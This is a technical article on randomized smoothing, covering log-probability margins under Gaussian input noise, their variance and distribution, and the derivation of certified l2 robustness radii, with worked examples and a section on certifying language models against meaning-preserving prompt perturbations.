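# Log-probability margins under input noise as a measure of prediction variance and certified robustness

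## Classifier scores, margins and randomized smoothing

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a network that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel a copy that people can't tell apart from the original. One way to measure how stable a prediction is is to run the network on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and record the log-probability margin for each copy. This margin is the log-probability of the predicted class minus that of its strongest rival. If the margins are large and close together, the noise hardly affects the prediction. If they scatter on both sides of zero, the label depends on the particular noise added.

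Randomized smoothing replaces the network's single answer with a majority vote over the same noisy copies of the input. A theorem then gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the outcome of the vote. That distance depends on how often the predicted class wins, that is, how often the margin is above zero.

### Logits, softmax and log-probabilities

For an input $x$ and $K$ possible classes, the last layer of a network produces $K$ numbers $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, one for each class. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative or very large, and they have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that are all positive and add up to one:

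$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x))}{\sum_j \exp(z_j(x))}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$. The second term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

$$\log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b$$

A gap between log-probabilities is therefore exactly a gap between logits. Write $c$ for the class whose stability is in question. The log-probability margin is

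$$m(x) = \log p_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} \log p_k(x) = z_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} z_k(x)$$

and it is positive exactly when the network returns $c$. The class $c$ stays the same while the noise varies, so a noisy copy on which some other class wins has a negative margin. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, work with the same quantity. They point out that the prediction depends only on differences between logits, and they use the name "classification margins" for the gaps between the majority class and each of the other classes. The log-probability margin is the smallest of those gaps.

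### Three quantities that share the name "margin"

Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph the logits 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The log-probability margin of "cat" over "dog" is 4 − 2 = 2, and the difference between their softmax probabilities is 0.844 − 0.114 = 0.73.

The input-space margin is the distance from the input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. It depends on the three logits and on how fast they change as the input moves. For example, let the input have two coordinates and let the logits be linear in them. After a move of $u$ in the first coordinate and $v$ in the second, "cat" stays at 4, "dog" becomes $2 + 3u + 4v$ and "fox" becomes $1 + 6u - 8v$. In its steepest direction, the "dog" logit rises by 5 per unit of distance, so it reaches 4 after a distance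 of 2/5 = 0.4. The "fox" logit rises by 10 per unit in its own steepest direction and reaches 4 after 3/10 = 0.3. The input-space margin is therefore 0.3, and the nearest boundary is with "fox", the class with the lowest logit at the original input.

Now multiply every logit by three. The order of the classes is the same at every point, so no label changes anywhere.

| | Original logits | Logits times three |
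|---|---|---|
| Log-probability margin | 2 | 6 |
| Difference of softmax probabilities | 0.73 | 0.995 |
| Input-space margin | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A network can thus have a much larger log-probability margin than another and be no harder to fool. The softmax difference has the further drawback that it cannot exceed 1, so large changes in the logits barely affect it once the winning class has nearly all the probability.

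Converting a score gap into a distance requires a limit on how fast the gap can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) states that if a two-class classifier returns the sign of a single score $f(x)$, and the Lipschitz constant of $f$ is at most $L$, the label cannot change within a distance of $|f(x)|/L$ from $x$. A good value of $L$ is hard to find for a deep network. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid upper limit, but it is often so high that the guaranteed distance is close to zero.

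### Adversarial perturbations, and attacks compared with proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ chosen to make the classifier get $x + \delta$ wrong. The usual measure of its size here is the $\ell_2$ norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, which is straight-line distance with one coordinate for each color value of each pixel. The input-space margin is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

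Perturbation lengths in this field are conventionally measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On the more familiar scale of 0 to 255, an $\ell_2$ length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that modern classifiers without a defense often fall to nearly 0% accuracy against perturbations of length 0.5.

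The $\ell_2$ norm does not suit every threat. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels a lot, so the number of altered pixels describes that attack better. An $\ell_2$ guarantee covers the sticker only if the $\ell_2$ norm of the change it makes to the image is below the guaranteed radius.

Researchers have defended classifiers in two ways. The first, empirical defense, makes known attacks fail, most successfully through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. A failed attack on such a network doesn't show that other attacks will fail too, and earlier defenses have a poor record against new attacks. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) recall that a later attack broke a defense called model distillation. They also recall the claim that adversarial images would rarely work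 in the physical world because cameras move, which was refuted when other researchers built perturbations that survive rotation and scaling.

Certified defenses prove that the prediction is constant throughout some region around the input. Exact methods determine whether a label-changing perturbation of a given size exists. Conservative methods either prove that none exists or give no answer, sometimes even when the input is safe. A certified radius from a conservative method is therefore a lower bound on the input-space margin of the classifier it certifies. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and that even those networks needed a special kind of training that limited what they could learn.

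### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

Randomized smoothing starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier $f$, which returns the class with the highest logit. Gaussian input noise $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ adds to each coordinate of the input an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those numbers. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that the base classifier returns most often under this noise:

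$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; \Pr\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = k\big)$$

The vote probability $p_A$ is the probability of that most common class, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up. If $c$ is the most common class, then $p_A = \Pr(m(x + \varepsilon) > 0)$, which is the share of the margin distribution above zero. A noisy copy with a margin of 0.01 and one with a margin of 10 each count as one vote.

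Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ returns the same class at every point closer to $x$ than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. The next section but one gives the proof. This $R$ is the certified radius. In practice most people assume the worst about the runner-up, namely that it receives all the remaining votes. Then $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula shortens to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which gives a positive radius only if $p_A$ exceeds one half.

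With $\sigma = 0.5$, a vote probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16. When several other classes divide the remaining votes, the short form gives a smaller radius than the full formula. For example, if $p_A = 0.8$ and the runner-up has 0.05, the full formula gives 0.62 and the short form gives 0.42.

Carlini and colleagues use "margin" in another sense, for the difference between the two highest vote probabilities. This margin describes the whole vote, whereas the log-probability margin is measured on a single noisy copy.

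The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$. The base network $f$ may still have adversarial examples very close to $x$, so deploying it without the vote removes the protection. A certified prediction can also be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that random noise can protect against a carefully chosen perturbation because the noise is much larger and drowns it out. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical $\ell_2$ length of about 194. Smoothing at this noise level certifies predictions against perturbations with lengths of around 1.

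For a fixed vote probability, doubling $\sigma$ doubles the radius. But more noise also destroys more of the image, which lowers the vote probability, so no single noise level is best at both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports this trade-off on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, one smoothed classifier labels 74.4% of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 34.8% at radius 1.5, but zero at radius 2. With $\sigma = 1$, the same classifier labels only 56.0% correctly, but has a certified accuracy of 24.0% at radius 2.

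Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so users estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. The certificate therefore holds with a high probability that they set in advance, commonly 99.9%.

### Where smoothing came from and why it suits large networks

The first guarantee of this kind came from research on privacy. Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation on a database so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If a network satisfies the privacy condition, an attacker's small changes to the pixels cannot change its average output much. Their system, PixelDP, averaged the softmax scores over many draws of noise instead of counting votes. It gave the first certified accuracy figures for a large ImageNet network, Google's Inception-v3.

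The privacy argument gave a much smaller radius than necessary. Li and others improved it later in 2018 with tools from information theory. Cohen and colleagues then dropped the privacy argument, counted votes, and proved the formula above. They also proved that it is tight, meaning that no one can certify a larger $\ell_2$ ball from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. Certifying a larger radius for the same votes requires more knowledge about the base classifier, such as the size of its scores.

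The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which is the main reason the method is used on large networks. It requires only the ability to run the network, without analyzing its layers or bounding their Lipschitz constants. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) certified the commercial image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai only by querying them, without access to the underlying models.

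The base classifier must classify noisy images accurately, however, and an ordinary network does not. Cohen and colleagues trained the classifier on noisy images. Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser, a second network that removes the Gaussian noise, in front of a standard pretrained ImageNet network. This raised the smoothed network's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 31% without access to the classifier's internals, and to 33% with access. Carlini and colleagues later used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, as the denoiser. They combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier and retrained neither. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the classifier on the cases where the denoiser's errors in estimating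 the noise do the most harm.

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 16% | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71% | 54% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% |

The first figure is the one Carlini and colleagues list for PixelDP. The last row uses only 100 test images, so each image counts for one percentage point, and the three-point lead at radius 0.5 could easily be due to chance. However, the earlier diffusion method with a fine-tuned classifier reached 68% and 59% on the same 100 images, so some real improvement is likely.

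In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defense that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet images. Hu and colleagues have since built a two-billion-parameter network whose layers keep the Lipschitz constant at 1 by design, and it reaches a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1. Its guarantee is unconditional and needs no noise, whereas *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists the large number of samples among the main obstacles to using smoothing at scale. Smoothing still has much higher certified accuracy at this radius. The diffusion-based results lead partly because they use models pretrained on extra data, but Cohen and colleagues obtained 37% in 2019 with a far smaller network and no extra data.

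## Measuring the margin over many noisy copies of an input

Randomized smoothing already runs the network on many noisy copies of an input to collect votes, and the same runs give the margin distribution. The only extra work is to store the margin for each copy along with the winning label. This requires the logits or the probabilities of all classes, so it won't work with a service that returns only a label.

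### The procedure

1. Fix the input $x$ and the noise level $\sigma$.
2. Fix the reference class $c$. In smoothing, this is the class that wins most often in a first, small batch of noisy copies.
3. Draw $n$ new noise vectors $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$ independently from $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$.
4. Run the base classifier on each noisy copy and record the margin $m_i = m(x + \varepsilon_i)$.
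5. Calculate the mean $\bar m$, the variance $s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2$, a low quantile and the share of margins below zero.

The low quantile shows how low the margin gets, leaving aside the rarest extremes. With 1,000 margins, for example, the tenth smallest is an estimate of the value that the margin falls below on 1% of noisy copies. The share of margins below zero is the share of votes that $c$ loses.

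Some researchers use the correct label as the reference class. A negative margin then means that the network misclassifies that copy, whereas with the majority class it means only that the network's prediction for that copy differs from the majority class. The two margins are the same when the majority class is correct.

The photograph from the previous section has logits 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox". When noise shifts its two coordinates by $u$ and $v$, the "cat" logit exceeds the "dog" logit by $2 - 3u - 4v$ and the "fox" logit by $3 - 6u + 8v$. The margin is the smaller of these two differences. The table gives ten invented noise vectors of a size typical for $\sigma = 0.25$.

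| Copy | $u$ | $v$ | Lead over "dog" | Lead over "fox" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 5.0 | −0.2 |
| 7 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 9 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
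| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The mean margin is 1.49, the variance is 1.51 and the standard deviation is 1.23. Two of the ten margins are below zero, so "cat" wins 80% of the votes. Ten copies are far too few for a real measurement. Because these logits are linear, we can calculate the exact long-run values from the normal distribution: a mean of 1.20, a variance of 1.88 and 16.8% of margins below zero.

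### Why each copy needs its own rival

Without noise, the strongest rival of "cat" is "dog", but recording only the lead over "dog" on every copy would miss the failure on copy 3, where "fox" wins. In the table, that lead has a mean of 2.0 and is negative once. In the long run, it is negative on 5.5% of copies, about a third of the true failure rate of 16.8%.

The lead over a fixed rival is never smaller than the smallest lead over all rivals. Using a fixed rival therefore gives a mean margin that is too high or exactly right, and a failure rate that is too low or exactly right. The variance can be too high or too low.

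*FragileFlow* (2026), a paper on predictions that are correct but fragile, proves that a margin of this kind falls by at most $2e$ if a perturbation changes no class's score by more than $e$. The reference class's score falls by at most $e$, and the highest score among its rivals rises by at most $e$, even if a different class becomes the top rival.

In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) ran five smoothed ImageNet models on 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that, on average across the models, about half of the images received more than one label. Cohen and colleagues had mostly seen one class, or one class and a single competitor, but they had used only 100 copies for this step. A class that the model predicts for 1% of noisy copies is missing from 37% of batches of 100 copies,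 but almost never from a batch of 1,000.

Even with 1,000 copies, Däubener and colleagues could identify the runner-up of the whole vote with statistical confidence in only about 30% of cases, so it is often unclear which class to fix as the rival. Their count also doesn't measure rival switching directly. An image with two labels may have the same rival on every copy. When an image has only one label, the second-place class may still change many times across copies without affecting the vote, so detecting those changes requires the logits.

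### Where the variance comes from

For small noise, the margin is close to a linear function of the noise:

$$m(x + \varepsilon) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x) \cdot \varepsilon$$

The gradient $\nabla m(x)$ lists how fast the margin changes with each input coordinate. The last term is a sum of independent normal variables, and coordinate $i$ contributes a variance of $\sigma^2 (\partial m / \partial x_i)^2$. Adding these up gives the first-order formula

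$$\mathrm{Var}[m(x + \varepsilon)] \approx \sigma^2 \, \|\nabla m(x)\|_2^2$$

The margin is the difference between two logits, so its gradient is the difference between their gradients. Any effect of the noise that is common to both logits cancels out. For example, if each logit has a variance of 4 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance of the margin is 4 + 4 − 2 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.8. High variance in the individual logits therefore does not mean that the prediction is unstable.

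Larger noise also brings in the curvature of the margin. Let $H$ be the matrix of its second derivatives at $x$. The next term in the expansion is $\frac{1}{2}\varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon$, and its average is not zero. It shifts the mean margin by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} \, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the second derivatives along the separate coordinates. It also adds $\frac{\sigma^4}{2}\|H\|_F^2$ to the variance, where $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $H$.

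The shift can be large because an image has so many coordinates. Suppose the margin's second derivative is −0.0001 in each of the 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet picture. The trace is then about −15, and noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ lowers the mean margin by 1.9, a drop that can't be predicted from the clean image's margin alone.

Doubling $\sigma$ is an easy test of the linear approximation. If the approximation holds, the margin's variance quadruples and its mean stays the same. A clear departure from either result means that curvature matters at that noise level.

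Sharp bends have the same effect as smooth curvature, but the second derivatives at $x$ do not reflect them. In the example, the margin bends sharply wherever the strongest rival changes from "dog" to "fox". The first-order formula predicts a mean of 2 and, because the gradient of the margin has length 5 at the clean input, a variance of 0.0625 × 25 = 1.56. The true mean is 1.20 and the true variance is 1.88. In the long run, "fox" is the strongest rival on 37% of the copies, and the gradient there has length 10.

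The Gaussian Poincaré inequality gives an upper bound that holds at any noise level:

$$\mathrm{Var}[m(x + \varepsilon)] \;\le\; \sigma^2 \, \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla m(x + \varepsilon)\|_2^2\big] \;\le\; \sigma^2 L^2$$

Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. The first bound replaces the gradient at the clean input with an average over the noisy copies. It is exact for a linear margin. A quadratic term adds $\frac{\sigma^4}{2}\|H\|_F^2$ to the variance but twice that to the bound, so the bound loosens as the margin curves more. In the example, the variance is 1.88, the first bound is 3.31, and the Lipschitz bound with $L = 10$ is 6.25.

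*The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses the inequality to explain why a network with a small Lipschitz constant needs fewer noise samples. The paper applies it to class scores between 0 and 1, but it also holds for the margin. The second bound rarely gives a useful number, so it is easier to measure the variance than to bound it. A good Lipschitz constant is hard to find for a deep network, and the paper notes that the constant can overstate the observed variance.

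A measured variance also depends on the scale of the logits, so tripling them all multiplies it by nine. *Caliber* (2026), a paper on protecting models from being copied through services that return scores, reports that the margins of ResNet-50, a standard image network, may be ten times those of the much smaller MobileNetV2 on the same data. It corrects for this by dividing a variance by the square of the model's median margin over validation images. *Caliber* does this for noise added to the scores themselves, but the same division makes margin variances under input noise comparable between networks.

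### Four quantities called variance

Papers on smoothing use the word "variance" for at least four quantities. The table gives the value of each in the example, using 1,000 copies for those that depend on the number of copies.

| Quantity | What varies | Value in the example | Effect of more noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin variance | Noise on one input | 1.88 | Estimate settles at a fixed value |
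| Variance of the hard vote | Noise on one input | 0.14 | Estimate settles at a fixed value |
| Variance of the estimated mean margin | The whole batch of noise vectors | 0.0019 | Shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ |
| Variance across retrained models | Random choices in training | Needs several networks | None |

The hard vote is 1 if the reference class wins a copy and 0 if it loses. Its variance is $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of winning, and it never exceeds 0.25. The vote's variance can be high even when the margin's variance is tiny. Delattre and colleagues give the example of a score spread evenly around the threshold of one half. However narrow the spread is, the vote is 1 half the time, so its variance is 0.25. Conversely, if the margins range from 5 to 25, their variance is large, but the vote is always the same and has zero variance.

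The Monte Carlo variance, in the third row, describes the measurement and not the network. Repeating the whole procedure with new noise gives a slightly different mean, but the difference becomes negligible with enough copies. Using more copies doesn't reduce the margin variance, so it makes the estimate more precise without making an unstable prediction more stable.

The fourth quantity matters when people train the same network several times with different random seeds. Horváth and colleagues write each logit as a clean part, which varies between trained networks, plus a part caused by the input noise. They assume the two parts are independent, so the variance of a class's lead over a rival is the sum of a retraining term and a noise term. The retraining term is zero for one fixed network but not in their analysis of ensembles, where averaging several networks reduces both terms.

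### How close the distribution is to normal

If the margin were normally distributed, its mean and variance would determine the whole distribution, and therefore the vote probability and the certified radius. The first-order approximation supports assuming normality, since a linear function of Gaussian noise is exactly normal.

Horváth and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption on logits. They trained 50 copies of ResNet20, a small image network, with different seeds, and ran them on 100 images with 1,000 noise vectors each. They plotted the observed distributions and covariances against those of a Gaussian model. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the agreement was excellent, and the average effect of the noise on a logit was very close to zero. At $\sigma = 1.0$ the average effect varied much more widely, because the network was no longer close to linear over such distances. A Gaussian centered on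 the mean logit under noise still fitted the shape well, but one centered on the logit of the clean image was notably mismatched.

This is good evidence that individual logits of a small, noise-trained network are roughly normal around their noisy mean. It is weaker evidence about the margin's lower tail, which determines the vote share when a class almost always wins. A plotted curve can fit the data well in the middle and badly in the tails, and only about one of 1,000 draws falls in a tail with probability 0.001. The margin is also measured against the strongest rival, which makes it the smallest of several logit differences, and the smallest of several normal variables is not normal.

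In the example, both leads are exactly normal, but the margin is skewed towards low values. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have 19% of its margins below zero, close to the true 16.8%, but it fits poorly further into the lower tail. Margins more than three standard deviations below the mean occur on 0.9% of copies, almost seven times as often as under the normal distribution.

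The normal estimate can have larger errors when the margins form two peaks, which can happen if noise hides a feature the prediction depends on, such as the cat's ears, in only some of the copies. Suppose 90% of the margins lie around 5 and the other 10% around −3, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall mean is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 2.45. A normal distribution with these values would have 4% of margins below zero, but the true share is 10%. With two equal groups around 8 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, the normal estimate is 10% and the true share is almost zero.

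A histogram of the recorded margins shows either shape without further sampling. Counting the margins below zero is also safer than calculating their share from the mean and variance.

### Margin shifts in language models

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) applies the same statistics to prompts. The perturbations preserve a prompt's meaning, and include changes to the layout of the answer options, typing errors and invisible characters. The tasks are classification tasks in which the first word or symbol the model generates determines the answer.

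They use a geometric margin. Let $y$ be the correct answer and $w_k$ the weights that turn the model's last internal features into the logit of class $k$. Then

$$\rho = \min_{k \neq y} \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|w_y - w_k\|_2}$$

This is the distance from the features to the nearest decision boundary, and it has the same sign as the log-probability margin of the correct class. The minimum is taken separately for each perturbed prompt, so the closest rival class can differ between prompts. Dividing by the weights removes the problem of scale, at least for the last layer.

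The margin shift is the margin of the perturbed prompt minus that of the original. For each prompt, Zhou and colleagues define the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\nu$ of this shift. The true distribution of prompt changes is unknown, so they compute both over a reference distribution that is uniform over a box of possible feature changes.

The answer becomes wrong when the shift is $-\rho$ or lower, which means that it lies at least $\rho + \mu$ below its mean. If $\rho + \mu$ is positive, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of this to

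$$\frac{\nu}{(\rho + \mu)^2}$$

whatever the shape of the distribution. With a margin of 2, a mean shift of −0.5 and a variance of 0.2, at most 8.9% of perturbations can cause an error. With no mean shift the limit would be 5%. To carry the result over to real prompt changes, the method assumes that they are at most some factor more likely than uniform ones to land in any part of the box, and that they rarely fall outside it. The limit is then multiplied by that factor, and the probability of falling outside is added.

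The main theorem uses two other inequalities, Hoeffding's and Bernstein's, which also depend on the largest shift $r$ anywhere in the box. At the experiments' permitted error rate of 10%, they require $\rho + \mu$ to be more than $2.1r$ and $3r$, respectively. The mean shift $\mu$ can't exceed $r$, so any prompt that meets either condition has a margin above $r$. Such a prompt cannot fail anywhere in the box, so a statistical bound is unnecessary. Chebyshev's inequality doesn't involve $r$, so a small variance can help there.

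The Chebyshev version certified more prompts in the experiments, too. Zhou and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 200 prompts per task and 200 variants of each prompt. They also tried correcting each logit by subtracting its predicted average shift.

| Share of prompts certified with Chebyshev's inequality | Layout changes | Layout changes, corrected | Text changes | Text changes, corrected |
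|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

Accuracy on perturbed versions of the certified prompts was close to 100%. However, the guarantee applies to random changes, not to the worst change an attacker could find by searching.

The gains from the correction support the paper's main claim, that the mean shift matters as much as the spread. If perturbations push the average margin far enough towards zero, reducing the variance can't make up for it. Horváth and colleagues saw the same kind of shift in image networks at high noise. The gains may differ in size on other tasks, since Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the perturbations lowered accuracy by more than 1%. The correction also lowered accuracy on the original prompts by between 1% and 16% on average, depending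 on the model and the type of change.

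## From the margin distribution to the certified radius

The vote probability $p_A$ of the reference class $c$ is the share of the margin distribution above zero when the noise is centered on $x$. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ moves the center to $x + \delta$, where the margins have a different, unmeasured distribution. A certificate has to bound how far the vote probability can fall after this shift, using only $p_A$.

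### Why the worst base classifier is a half-space

Noise around $x$ and noise around $x + \delta$ can produce the same noisy copies, but with different probabilities. Let $r = \|\delta\|_2$ be the length of the perturbation. At a point $z$, the density after the attack divided by the density before it is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The ratio depends on $z$ only through $\delta \cdot (z - x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the perturbation. The attack makes points far in that direction more likely and points on the opposite side less likely.

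Cohen and colleagues then look for the base classifier that would be worst for the defender. It must return $c$ on a region that has probability $p_A$ before the attack, and that region should have as little probability as possible afterwards. The way to build it is to start with the points where the ratio is lowest and keep adding points until their total probability reaches $p_A$. Because the ratio rises steadily along $\delta$, these points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$:

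$$A = \big\{z : \delta \cdot (z - x) \le \sigma r\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)\big\}$$

No other region with a probability of at least $p_A$ before the attack has a lower probability than $A$ after it. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample. Let $t$ be the density ratio on the boundary of $A$, and let $T$ be any other such region. Compared with $A$, $T$ adds some points and omits others. Before the attack, the added points are at least as probable in total as the omitted ones. The ratio is above $t$ at every added point and at most $t$ at every omitted point, so the attack multiplies the total probability of the added points by at least $t$ and that of the omitted points by at most $t$. After the attack, $T$ therefore still has at least as much probability as $A$.

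The rest is a calculation in one dimension. The component of the noise along $\delta$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attack shifts its mean by $r$. The probability of $A$ after the attack is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the lowest vote share that $c$ can have at distance $r$. It stays above one half, so that $c$ keeps its majority, as long as

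$$r < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The bound depends only on the radius of the perturbation, not its direction, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes when restating it.

Take noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ and suppose that the margin is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero lies two standard deviations below the mean, so $p_A = \Phi(2) = 0.977$ and $R = 0.5 \times 2 = 1.0$. The guaranteed vote share falls with distance:

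| Length of the perturbation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible share of votes for $c$ | 97.7% | 93.3% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 50.0% |

Close to the certified radius, only a bare majority is guaranteed. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this to make the vote nearly tied, so a procedure that abstains when the result is unclear would often abstain. To guarantee a share of at least 60%, for example, we can solve for the distance at which the lowest possible share falls to 0.6, which gives a radius of $0.5 \times (2 - 0.253) = 0.87$.

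The formula doesn't include the number of pixels either, because only the component of the noise along $\delta$ matters, and its standard deviation is $\sigma$ at any image size. In the example, the certified perturbation is twice as long as the noise's standard deviation in the same direction, so it is only loosely true that large noise drowns out a small perturbation. Image size affects the radius indirectly. Cohen and colleagues argue that a high-resolution image can tolerate a higher $\sigma$ before the noise destroys the content that identifies its class, and a higher $\sigma$ allows larger radii.

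The theorem can also be read as a Lipschitz bound. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result by other researchers, which implies that $\Phi^{-1}$ of the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$, meaning that it changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. This transformed vote share starts at $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and must fall to zero before $c$ loses its majority, so dividing $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by $1/\sigma$ gives the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ again. This is the same rule as dividing a score by its Lipschitz constant, except that the constant comes from the noise and doesn't have to be derived from the network's layers.

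Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, extend the worst-region argument to other kinds of noise. For most of them the worst region is not a simple half-space, so one of their methods follows the attack in very small steps. Let $v(p)$ be the fastest rate, per unit of distance, at which a region with probability $p$ can gain probability. The rivals of $c$ start with a total share of $1 - p_A$ and need one half to win, so the radius is at least

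$$\int_{1 - p_A}^{1/2} \frac{dp}{v(p)}$$

For Gaussian noise, $v(p) = \phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density, and the integral is again $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The rate is very low when $p$ is close to zero, so the radius grows steeply as $p_A$ approaches 1. Yang and colleagues give an example with different noise and a different measure of perturbation length, in which the rate is constant over nearly the whole range and the radius is proportional to $p_A - \frac{1}{2}$.

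### Counting the runner-up separately

The short formula gives all the lost votes to one rival. If we know that no single rival has a share above $p_B$, we can do better. The same argument, applied to a half-space on the far side of $x$, shows that a perturbation of length $r$ can raise the runner-up's share to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. Class $c$ stays ahead if its lowest possible share is above this:

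$$\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma} > \Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{r}{\sigma}$$

Solving for $r$ gives the full formula of Cohen and colleagues:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The proof that no larger radius is possible uses the same two half-spaces. They don't overlap as long as $p_A + p_B \le 1$, so one base classifier can return $c$ on the first and the runner-up on the second. It assigns the region between them to other classes, with enough classes that none has a vote share above $p_B$. This classifier has exactly the required vote shares at $x$, and any perturbation longer than $R$ that points directly at the second half-space changes the result of the vote. Vote shares alone therefore can't certify a radius larger than $R$, because the certificate would be false for this classifier.

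With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the two formulas agree. With three, they can differ. In the photograph example, "cat" gets 83% of the votes at $\sigma = 0.25$, "fox" about 11% and "dog" about 5%. The short formula gives a radius of 0.24 and the full one 0.27.

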